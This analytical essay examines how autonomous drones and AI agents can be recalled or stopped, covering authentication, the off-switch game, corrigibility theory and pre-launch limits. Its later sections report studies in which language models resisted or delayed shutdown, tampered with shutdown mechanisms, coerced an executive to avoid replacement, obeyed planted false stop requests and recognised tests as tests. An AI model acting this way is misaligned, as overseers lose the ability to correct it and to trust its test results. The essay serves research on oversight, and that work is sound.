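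Oktenli proposes to withdraw permission immediately and restore it slowly. Before attacking again, the weapon would need good readings over some period, confirmation from an independent source, new approval from an operator, or a combination of these. Similarly, a thermostat switches the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one so that it doesn't keep switching on and off. Oktenli would also tie each permission to the evidence that justified it, so that the permission would lapse if the target track or the software version changed before the attack. Testers would jam the weapon and record what it was permitted to do at every moment.

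He sees this as compatible with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, under which weapons should be designed to break off an attack or get further input from an operator if they cannot finish it within the set limits of time and place.

Oktenli raises the objection that an enemy would jam continuously to create a safe area. He answers that the weapon could go on navigating, tracking and relaying data, and might still attack some kinds of target if several of its own sensors agreed. This only partly answers the objection, because a truck that the drone is allowed to track but not attack is still safe. Slow recovery could even let the enemy jam less. If the software required 30 seconds of clean signal before allowing another attack, one short burst of jamming every 29 seconds would keep the weapon from attacking. Oktenli argues from engineering practice and reports no tests, so the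 size of this effect is unclear.

The principle is easier to apply to a stop order. Once a drone has accepted one, it should resume its attack only after a new, authentic order, even if it loses the link again and its normal lost-link behaviour is to continue.

### Proving that the order is genuine

Forging a stop order would be cheaper for the enemy than shooting a drone down, and a single broadcast might disarm the whole group.

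The simplest protection is a secret number, called a key, that headquarters and the drone share. Headquarters uses the key and the text of the order to calculate a short code, which it sends with the order. The drone repeats the calculation and obeys only if the codes match. But if a drone comes down intact, the enemy may recover its key and can then stop the other 99 drones if they all carry the same one.

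Digital signatures avoid this problem. Headquarters signs the order with a private key that it never puts on a drone, and the drone carries only a public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The order must also include a serial number or timestamp so that the enemy cannot record a genuine stop order and replay it later.

Good cryptography makes guessing a valid order practically impossible, but it adds ways for a genuine order to fail. A technician may load an outdated key. If jamming cuts off a drone's satellite time, its clock may drift, causing the drone to reject a valid order as expired. The only officers who can sign an order may be dead. Designers can relax the checks to avoid such failures, but this makes a forgery more likely to succeed.

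American missiles on test flights carry a destruct system that a safety officer can trigger by radio. The US Air Force used one to destroy an unarmed Minuteman III over the Pacific in November 2023. In 1990, the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed in the journal Science & Global Security that deployed nuclear missiles carry a similar system, so that a government could destroy one launched by accident or without authorization. No nuclear power has publicly acknowledged adopting the idea.

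The usual explanation is that governments fear an enemy could steal the destruct codes and destroy a retaliatory strike in flight. Even the suspicion that this was possible might weaken deterrence. Giving each missile its own code would limit the damage from one theft, but nobody can entirely rule out a traitor or a flaw in the equipment. Governments have relied instead on controls before launch, such as locks that keep a warhead from arming without a code.

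The argument for leaving out a stop function is weaker for attack drones. A forged order might stop one night's attack, but that is a much smaller loss than the state's nuclear deterrent, and the state could change the keys before the next launch.

Even a drone that accepts a genuine order needs room to carry it out. At 100 kilometres an hour, banked at 45 degrees, it turns in a circle with a radius of about 80 metres. To miss a truck by 10 metres, it has to start turning about 40 metres away, or a second and a half before impact. An order that arrives later will probably change only where the drone explodes. Over a town, even if the order arrives early, someone must still decide where to put down an armed aircraft.

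### The chance of stopping all of them

Suppose a state sends a stop order to 100 drones, and each has a 2 percent chance of missing it. If the failures are independent, the chance that every drone receives the order is 0.98 to the 100th power, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one misses it is about 87 percent. To cut that to 5 percent, the state would need to reduce each drone's chance of missing the order to about 1 in 2,000.

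The calculation depends heavily on the drones failing independently, but they can share causes of failure besides a jammer. They may all run the same faulty software, carry keys that the same technician loaded, or depend on a transmitter that the enemy has just destroyed. In every row of the table below, each drone has about a 2 percent chance of missing the order, but the causes differ.

| Cause of failure | At least one drone misses the order | All 100 miss it |
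|---|---|---|
| Separate faults in each drone | 87% | Practically never |
| A 1% chance that jamming blocks all of them; otherwise a 1% chance of a separate fault in each | 64% | 1% |
| A 2% chance that jamming blocks all of them | 2% | 2% |

On average, about two of the 100 drones miss the order, whether their faults are independent or share a cause. A shared cause makes a perfect recall more likely, but it also makes a complete failure possible. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more drones miss the order is only about 1 in 30,000. If one jammer is the sole cause, there is a 1 in 50 chance that all 100 miss it and continue. A state would prefer the shared risk if it worried about a single strike ending a ceasefire, and separate faults if it worried about a mass attack continuing.

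Repeating the order helps only if the transmissions can fail separately. If three transmissions each had an independent 2 percent chance of missing a given drone, the chance that any of the 100 drones would miss all three would be less than 0.1 percent. Three transmissions into the same jamming may be no better than one. Sending the order on a second frequency, or relaying it from an aircraft in a different direction, does more to reduce the risk that every transmission fails for the same reason. The state would also want to know which drones had failed to respond, but a drone can confirm receipt only by transmitting, and the same jamming may block its reply.

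### Attacks without a link

Some drones have nothing that could receive a stop order. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, that Ukraine had used ten such drones against Russian soldiers near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) also recounts the claim. The quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then searched a set area and attacked whatever they recognised as a target, according to *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report from Glavcom. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones went in afterwards and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

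The evidence for this account is thin. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in drones. Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* reports that a military unit carried out the test and that he said he was not present. Glavcom adds that there is no video of the attack. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the attack and officially forbids AI from making the final choice of target.

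The date of the test is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal places it around mid-2024, but Glavnoe says it took place during counteroffensive operations, and Ukraine's main counteroffensive near Bakhmut was in 2023.

Tom's Hardware calls the interview the most compelling evidence yet that people have died on an AI's decision alone. The interview is more specific than the best-known earlier claim, a 2021 UN report that suggested a Turkish-made drone might have attacked autonomously in Libya but confirmed no deaths. But it is still one man's second-hand account. Small Wars Journal points out that drones without a data link may leave no video or operator logs, so outsiders may never be able to check his account.

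There is more physical evidence for the second case. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported on 24 August that Ukrainian investigators believed an AI system had guided the attack without an operator. According to Meduza's summary, they examined wreckage from this drone and others of the same Molniya type, and found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of them transmitting. The computer's memory was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the stored images of the terrain and the code, which they said showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

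They think the Russian operators chose the gas station and the software chose the exact target there, probably propane tanks. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there.

The code is the evidence that the drone chose its own target. The missing antenna does not prove this, since the drone could have followed a preset route, as the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita notes in *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. Whether anyone could have recalled the drone depends on the antenna. Radio silence alone would not prove that recall was impossible, because a drone can receive orders without transmitting.

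Almost all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which is at war with the country it accuses. The newspaper's reporters saw two unexploded drones from other attacks and photographed the Nvidia computer inside each. Nvidia confirmed that a photographed device was its product. But the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, told the newspaper that if the findings are correct, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

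A stop order would probably not have saved them even if the drone could have received one, since its operators had sent it to attack a gas station and showed no sign of wanting to call it back. If the Bakhmut test happened as Kokhanovskyy describes, the risk there was different, because the unit could not have called off the drones if a Ukrainian patrol had entered the search area after launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that once a drone is jammed, only the inputs made before launch matter in deciding who is responsible. Those inputs are also the only way an owner can control a drone built without a receiver.

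## Whether an AI system carries out a stop order

A weapon can receive a stop order, verify that it is authentic and still not carry it out. The software may misread the order, someone may have tampered with the software, or the system may give more weight to finishing its task than to the order. A drone that only recognises targets can fail in the first two ways but not the third, because it does no planning. The agent in the power grid can fail in all three ways.

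### Misread orders, altered software and unfinished tasks

In a drone, a misread order is an ordinary programming fault. The programmers may have written code for an order that arrives in flight, but none for an order that arrives while the drone waits beside a road with its engine off. Testers can look for such faults by sending the order while the drone is in each of its modes, and a simple drone has few modes.

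An agent has no comparable list of modes, since its response to an order depends on all the other text it has taken in. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into records of half-finished programming tasks. One request said that the agent had used 95 percent of its budget and must terminate immediately. The model Kimi K3 treated a request of this kind as a deadline, responding, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

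Tampering is a less obvious danger, because the enemy usually wants the weapon to stop. But an enemy that has turned a weapon against its owner would want it to ignore the owner's stop orders, and so would anyone hoping to wreck a ceasefire. To alter a drone, they would have to reach its software before launch, perhaps through a supplier, or corrupt an update. An AI agent working inside the enemy's network is more exposed, because the enemy could have written any file it reads there.

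The drone's flight software has no goal beyond following its rules. Its designers may have programmed it to ignore orders in the last second before impact, but anyone with the code can find that rule. Reading an agent's code won't show how it will resolve a conflict between its goal and a stop order, because that depends on what its model learned in training. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that older methods of hazard analysis work best when engineers can trace a failure to a broken component. An agent can continue after a stop order even if none of its components is broken.

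### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal does worse at that goal if someone switches it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines what would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch working.

In the game, a machine can take a proposed action at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means telling a human what it proposes and waiting. The human then either lets the action go ahead or switches the machine off. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the human. The human knows what the action is worth, but the machine has only a probability estimate.

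Suppose the agent in the grid is about to cut off a substation. With probability 0.8 the substation supplies an enemy radar, and cutting it off is worth +10 to the agent's commander. With probability 0.2 it supplies a hospital, and cutting it off is worth −20. Switching itself off is worth 0. The other two choices compare as follows:

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the commander stops the attack on the hospital.

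Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine of this kind never does worse by deferring to a human who always chooses correctly. It does better whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because it learns which from the human's decision.

Forged stop orders reduce that gain. If the enemy gets a forged order accepted in a fraction f of runs, regardless of what the substation supplies, deferring is worth 8(1 − f). At f = 0.5 this is 4, the same as acting at once. In 100 runs, forged orders would halt 40 attacks on radars, a loss of 400, while genuine orders would save 20 hospitals, a gain of 400. Above f = 0.5, a machine that reasons this way ignores stop orders.

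Commanders can also fail to stop a bad attack. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive a formula that covers both kinds of error. If half of the attacks on hospitals went ahead despite the option to stop them, deferring would be worth 8(1 − f) − 2, and the machine would ignore stop orders once f passed 0.25. Jamming could let bad attacks go ahead if the weapon treats silence as permission, because it would block genuine stop orders.

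The result depends even more on how confident the machine is.

| Probability that the target is the radar | Worth of acting | Worth of deferring, without forgeries | Share of forgeries above which the machine ignores orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. They conclude that an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is not much use.

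*The Off-Switch Game* is an argument about incentives, not a description of how any existing weapon or language model works, and it rests on strong premises. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. In the example, the machine must also know f, be unable to tell a forged order from a genuine one, and lose nothing by waiting. That last assumption fits a cyber agent that can work all night better than a drone one second from hitting a truck.

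A digital signature keeps out false orders. If the premises hold, it also preserves the machine's reason to obey genuine ones, because it keeps f low.

### Corrigibility

Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, who set four requirements. The system must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

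A machine that defers to people only because it is uncertain what they want may not stay open to correction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the problem of fully updated deference, because once the machine has learned all it can about what people want, it gains nothing more by waiting for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that can get its information elsewhere may do better to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

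Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), objects that programmers may make mistakes when they tell the machine what people could want. If they gave the agent no way to represent a hospital, it would be certain that every substation was a good target. Deferring would then never be worth more than acting, and it would be worth less if the agent expected even one forged stop order. The philosopher Sven Neth adds that a machine might not value new information.

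One response is to build the weapon so that it does not weigh a stop order against its target. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, so no target, however valuable, could outweigh the order. A weapon built on this principle would obey every stop order it accepted, however common forgeries were. Because some of those orders could be forged, its owner would depend entirely on the checks made before it accepts an order.

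In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves that machines meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown. If such a machine prefers what it expects from continuing to run over what it expects after shutdown, it tries to prevent shutdown. If it has the opposite preference, it tries to cause shutdown, which makes it useless.

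Thorstad replies that Thornley's main theorem describes a machine that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to. A request also gives the machine information, since people seldom interrupt a machine without a reason. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that AI could destroy humanity because nobody could switch it off, and his reply somewhat weakens that claim. The reply is less convincing in war, where an enemy also sends requests to stop.

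Thornley proposes training machines to prefer one course of events to another only when both last equally long, so that they have no reason to prolong their own operation. In 2026 Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in this way to collect coins on a small grid, and the agents did nearly as well as possible by the researchers' measures. Thorstad objects that those measures leave out a loss. An agent that could collect far more coins by lengthening its run still chooses at random between the short run and the long one, and there is no upper limit on the number of coins it may forgo. A loitering munition with such preferences might end its search early for no military reason, and few armies would accept that.

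### Tests of language models

Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether language models let people shut them down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the best-known experiment, which ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The researchers gave each model a series of simple maths problems and told it partway through that asking for the next one would shut it down. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems.

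According to Thorstad's account, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. An explicit instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Schlatter and colleagues report that, in the worst case, a model resisted in 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction.

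The models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any task. A state would naturally use the system prompt for a rule that its agent must always obey a stop order.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, reply in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025) that unclear instructions explain this behaviour. They ran a similar test 1,000 times on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as complying only if it immediately took a step towards shutdown. It complied 7 percent of the time without advance notice and 84 percent when told that a shutdown might come and that it must allow it. When the researchers also told it that shutdown took priority over everything else and how to carry it out, compliance reached 100 percent. Compliance stayed at 100 percent when they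 added that a newer model would replace it. The same wording worked on o3 and another OpenAI model.

Gemini's written reasoning supports their explanation. It included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of the failures without advance notice and in 89 percent of those with it.

Both groups trace the resistance to shutdown to the unfinished task, so their views are closer than their conclusions suggest. Schlatter's group thinks the most likely cause is training that rewards models for completing tasks, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. One reader of the DeepMind post objected that an explicit instruction outweighs the reasoning that leads a model to resist but doesn't remove it, and that developers can't write an instruction for every situation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their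 wording would work in other settings.

Unclear instructions are a weaker explanation for the results of a 2025 study by Anthropic. Anthropic placed leading models in a simulated company that planned to replace them, and they tried to coerce the executive responsible in 79 to 96 percent of runs, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). Most models did this even without an assigned goal. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

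The dispute over why an AI agent doesn't stop when ordered to matters less for weapons than for theories of AI. The agent keeps attacking whether it has put its task first or misunderstood its orders. Wartime orders are often unclear, and one such order made a Patriot battery fire by mistake.

In *ShutdownMod*, from October 2026, Biyani and colleagues gave seven newer models a tool for checking whether a stop request carried the operator's digital signature, so that the models could confirm who sent it. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on a second, and 1.4 percent in replayed sessions with real programmers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in at most 0.3 percent of cases in each of the three tests.

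The researchers also ran tests without the signature tool. Separately, they planted 32 false stop requests per model in data that the models read while working. The results below are for the second set of tasks.

| Model | Real requests not obeyed, with signature tool | Real requests not obeyed, without it | False requests obeyed, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
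| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When the models had no way to check whether a request was real, most of those that resisted false requests also disregarded many real ones, and the most obedient models were the easiest to fool. DeepSeek is a partial exception. The off-switch game predicts this kind of trade-off, although there is no evidence that the models calculate the way the machine in the game does. A tool for checking requests nearly removed the problem for Fable 5, which suggests that much of its disobedience came from doubt about who was asking.

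In the replayed sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the authentication tool had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi checked one request, found it valid and postponed stopping because its finished work was "unsubmitted". On all three sets, models failed least often when the request said that the task itself had been cancelled. This fits the idea that unfinished tasks cause the behaviour, and suggests that a stop order should withdraw the agent's goal as well as tell it to stop.

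Low failure rates add up over many agents, as they do over many drones. If 100 agents each had an independent 1.4 percent chance of continuing after a stop order, the chance that at least one would continue would be about 76 percent. If each agent's chance were 0.3 percent, it would be about 26 percent.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to a weapon. The tasks were all in programming, and the researchers blocked any commands the models tried to run. They measured only the response to a request that had already arrived, so a model that would have kept its operator from sending one could still count as fully compliant. Other AI models, acting as judges, identified most of the programming tests as tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before deployment less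 reliable. A state might also train a military model to be more obedient than these, or more persistent in completing its mission.

### Learning after deployment

All these results describe a model as it was when tested. Developers train most AI systems once and then leave the model unchanged, but a continual-learning system keeps updating itself from what it encounters in use. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that certifying a weapon that learns this way means less once it has begun to change. She adds that the drones reported in Ukraine in 2026 were not learning from the battlefield, so this is a problem for future weapons.

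If a weapon obeys a stop order in all 1,000 test runs, its owner can be about 95 percent confident that it will disobey less than 0.3 percent of the time. After an update in the field, that figure applies to an earlier version of the weapon. If 100 drones each learn separately, they become 100 different versions, none of which the owner has tested.

How learning affects a stop order depends on which part of the weapon learns. If only the recognition model updates, the flight software will still carry out the order, but the owner may need to send stop orders more often. Areej gives the example of a weapon that adapts to new data and begins to classify a civilian vehicle as a military target. An enemy could make such errors more likely with decoys and camouflage, since the weapon would learn from scenes the enemy had arranged.

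The risk is greater if the part that decides whether to continue also learns. A system that earns a reward for each completed attack earns nothing for an attack that someone stops, so it may drift towards behaviour that makes stop orders rarer or less effective. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that learning methods called off-policy can avoid this, because they estimate the value of the best behaviour rather than the behaviour the system followed. If interruptions are not too frequent, such a system learns the same behaviour as it would have without them. Designers would have to choose such a method before release.

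Learning can also make a machine less likely to obey a stop order, even when the stop function works perfectly. In the off-switch game, a machine whose confidence rises from 0.8 to 0.99 in the field goes from tolerating forged stop orders in up to half its runs to tolerating them in only 2 percent. The higher confidence might be justified, or it might rest on evidence the enemy supplied.

An agent's behaviour can shift even if its model stays the same, because its record of the mission keeps growing. In one set of tests by Biyani and colleagues, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6 percent near the start of a task to 6.1 percent near the end. In another set, Qwen's fell from 21.6 to 2.9 percent. A test at the start of a mission may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will respond to an order twelve hours later.

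Designers can limit these risks by keeping the stop function outside anything that learns, and by freezing the rest of the weapon's software until its owner has tested an update, which may also need a new legal review. The weapon then adapts more slowly when the enemy changes its camouflage. But if it can download a tested update during a mission, it has a link that could also carry a stop order. If a weapon learns on its own and has no link, its owner cannot stop it or find out how it has changed.

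## Limits set before launch

A weapon that nobody can reach after launch may still stop by itself. Its owner can give it a time limit, confine it to an area, restrict the kinds of target it attacks or cap the number of attacks. These limits work even when communications are jammed, and the enemy cannot trigger them with a forged order. But the owner has to choose them before launch, without knowing when a ceasefire will come or who will be in the area when the weapon attacks.

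Suppose the 100 drones in the example had carried timers that made them harmless after eight hours. None would have been live when the governments agreed to the ceasefire, twelve hours after launch. If each live drone had the same chance of striking or crashing in every hour, and 40 were left after twelve hours without timers, about 54 would have been left after eight. With timers, the state would therefore have lost up to 14 strikes before the ceasefire.

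### How a machine keeps to its limits

**Time.** The simplest timer is a counter in the flight software. It stops if the computer crashes, or if the drone shuts the computer down to save power while waiting beside a road, and it may restart from zero. A clock set by satellite signals can be spoofed. A more dependable design uses a fuze that can fire only on power from its own small battery. Once that battery is empty, the drone cannot detonate its warhead, whatever the software does.

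Engineers call this self-deactivation. The alternatives are self-destruction, in which the weapon blows itself up, and self-neutralisation, in which a mechanism disables it. Both need a part to work at the end of the weapon's life, whereas self-deactivation needs a part to run out. Self-destruction has another drawback, since forty drones exploding an hour into a ceasefire could look like forty violations.

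**Area.** The flight software compares the drone's position with a boundary stored as coordinates. An officer may enter the wrong coordinates, or take them from an old map that doesn't show a new housing estate. Spoofing, which uses false satellite signals, can make the drone miscalculate its position, so that it attacks outside the boundary while its software records it as inside. If jamming blocks the satellite signal, the drone has to estimate its position from its speed and heading. An unmeasured wind of 2 metres a second would make that estimate wrong by 1.2 kilometres after ten minutes. Matching the ground below against stored images corrects the error, but only while the camera can see the ground.

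Designers could make the drone stop attacking when it can no longer reliably determine its position. The enemy could then protect everything in the area with a jammer, just as it could against a drone that turns back when it loses its link.

Even an accurate boundary does not keep civilians out. A commander may draw it around an empty depot at six in the evening, and refugees may take the road past the depot at midnight. An area limit works best where civilians cannot go, and there are few such places on land. In his paper for CNAS, Work rates the risk from the CAPTOR mine as extremely low, partly because there was nothing civilian in the deep water where it lay.

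Area and time limits also depend on each other. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s, which Work describes, flew to the target ship's estimated position and then searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship doing 55 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 2,400 square kilometres after half an hour, and within four times that area after an hour. The larger the area, the more other ships it is likely to contain. The Pentagon's leaders likewise thought the risks of the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System would grow with the search area and the length of the mission.

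**Target type.** The software attacks only objects that match its target library, but it can mistake one thing for another. *A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009), from the Geneva demining centre GICHD, describes small anti-tank bombs that scan for a vehicle as they fall and destroy themselves at a set height if they have not identified one with confidence. They have limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some enemies make this harder. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (Klare, 2019) notes that fighters in recent wars have armed ordinary pickup trucks and hidden the weapons under tarpaulins. A target library does not help in a ceasefire, because army trucks still match it.

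**Number of attacks.** A drone that destroys itself in the strike can attack only once. The owner of a machine with a gun can limit its attacks with a counter or, more reliably, by loading fewer rounds. Limiting a group is harder. If a commander wants 100 drones to destroy no more than 20 trucks, the drones have to report their hits to one another over links that jamming may cut. Without those links, the only firm maximum is the number launched. Software has no ammunition, so its makers need other limits, such as the expiry dates in some malicious programs.

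### The rules for mines

States have required some weapons to become harmless on their own since 1907. The Hague Convention of that year on sea mines forbids unanchored contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. It also requires anchored contact mines to become harmless when they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss.

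The hour starts when control ends, which may be some time after the crew lays the mine. A drone could follow the same rule by starting a timer when it loses its link. It could keep flying while in contact with its operator, but would stop within an hour of losing contact. The enemy could still disarm the drone by jamming its link, but only by jamming it for the whole hour. This is a compromise between turning back at once and carrying on indefinitely, although it does nothing about mistakes during that hour.

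The convention had large gaps. It applied only if every country in the war had joined, and it let governments that lacked suitable mines convert their old ones "as soon as possible". The legal article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since. The convention also does not cover modern influence mines, which can detect a ship without touching it. The article still concludes that the convention influenced the customary law on sea mines.

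The rules for land mines are more exact. They are in the United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol has been in force since December 1998, and the United Nations lists 106 parties.

Its strictest requirements are for anti-personnel mines that artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance. Makers must design and build them so that no more than 10 percent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days.

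If all 1,000 remain, the backup has to disable 990 of them, so it can fail in no more than 1 percent of the mines that have failed to self-destruct. A design can achieve this if the two mechanisms fail for different reasons. For example, a flat battery may prevent an electronic self-destruct from working, but it also deactivates the mine. A fault that prevents self-destruction and leaves the mine live would break the rule.

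The protocol is much weaker on scattered anti-vehicle mines. It requires only that, "to the extent feasible", they have an effective self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup, and it sets no percentage for how reliably these must work. A drone waiting beside a road for a truck most resembles this kind of mine. Draft elements for an autonomous weapons treaty also contain a deactivation clause.

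The protocol also requires an army that scatters mines to record how many it used, of what type, where and when, and how long they take to self-destruct. After active hostilities end, the army must share these records with the other side, although it may withhold some for security reasons while either side's troops are on the other's territory. At a ceasefire, a state with drones on timers could similarly tell the enemy when the last timer will run out and which roads to close until then.

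### Failure rates in tests and in war

The 10 percent and one in 1,000 figures are design requirements. Cluster munitions show how far weapons can fall short of such requirements in war. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets, which should explode when they land. Those that fail, known as duds, stay on the ground.

The best-studied case is the Israeli M85, which experts considered the most reliable bomblet of its type. It has a fuze that detonates it on impact and a self-destruct mechanism that is meant to destroy it after a delay if the fuze fails. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared its reputation with what clearance teams found after its use in Iraq and Lebanon.

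| Weapon | Failure rate claimed or assumed | Failure rate found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| M85 in Iraq, 2003 | 0.74%, assumed by British commanders | Roughly 4% to 8%, from one expert's recollection |
| M85 at three sites in Lebanon, 2006 | Under 1%, in most published claims | 9.6% or more, 11.5% and 12.2% |
| Cluster munitions in American stocks | 2% to 5%, from some manufacturers | 10% to 30%, often reported by clearance specialists |

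The last row comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024). The figures for Iraq are weak evidence because nobody kept systematic records. They come mainly from a bomb-disposal expert's memory of finding two to four duds for every 49-bomblet shell.

The Lebanese figures are better. King and colleagues studied six sites in detail and could calculate a failure rate at three. At another, they found at least 20 duds in a square 50 metres across. At a failure rate of 1 percent, leaving that many duds would have taken about 40 shells landing on the same small target, and the ground showed no sign of such a heavy attack.

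The sample may make the M85 look worse than it was, because the researchers learned of a site only if someone had found duds there. But King and colleagues also left out shells that had failed to open properly, which made the M85 look better and at one site excluded 43 duds. It also helped that the bomblets were in good condition and that trained crews had fired them onto mostly hard ground. Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study, wants cluster munitions banned, but Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment. Norwegian and British tests had also found failure rates above 1 percent.

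The self-destruct prevented fewer duds than its makers hoped because some of the same faults disabled both it and the fuze it was supposed to back up. Many duds had been damaged as they left the shell, by the force of ejection, excessive spin or collisions with other bomblets. In many of them the damage stopped the bomblet from arming, so neither mechanism could work. The M85 failed less often than older American bomblets, but King and colleagues could not tell how much of this was due to the self-destruct and how much to newer and better manufacture.

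Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. Testers usually fire onto hard ground, where the impact fuze nearly always works, so they rarely test the self-destruct. If the fuze fails ten times in 1,000 firings, they test the self-destruct only ten times.

A manufacturer can also lower its reported failure rate by defining failure more narrowly. Some sources give the M85 a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 percent, which leaves out duds that had not armed. Those duds may still kill whoever picks them up. When researchers in Norway put unarmed duds in a concrete mixer to imitate rough handling, 24 percent exploded overall, and 19.4 percent of the M85s did, according to Norwegian People's Aid.

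Governments have found it hard to hold to a low failure rate. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left less than 1 percent unexploded. It reversed this in 2017 and let commanders use less reliable ones in extreme situations, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lithuania has since withdrawn from the treaty that bans cluster munitions. In *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), Norwegian People's Aid disputes claims that better self-destruct mechanisms have removed the danger, and does not accept that anyone can make a bomblet that fails only 1 percent of the time in combat.

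### What a drone maker's promise is worth

Suppose a company promises that each of its drones is 99 percent likely to destroy itself when its time is up. As with a stop order of the same reliability, there is still a one in three chance that at least one of the forty drones stays live. If the failure rate in war is ten times the promised rate, as it was for the M85 in Lebanon, about four drones will stay live, and the chance of at least one rises to 98.5 percent.

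The tenfold gap may not carry over to drones. The M85 is a small mechanical device that has to survive being thrown out of a spinning shell, while a drone has a gentler launch. According to GICHD, one weapons expert found electronic fuzes more reliable than mechanical ones, partly because a factory can test every circuit but only a sample of mechanical fuzes. A drone could also check its self-destruct before take-off and stay unarmed if the check failed.

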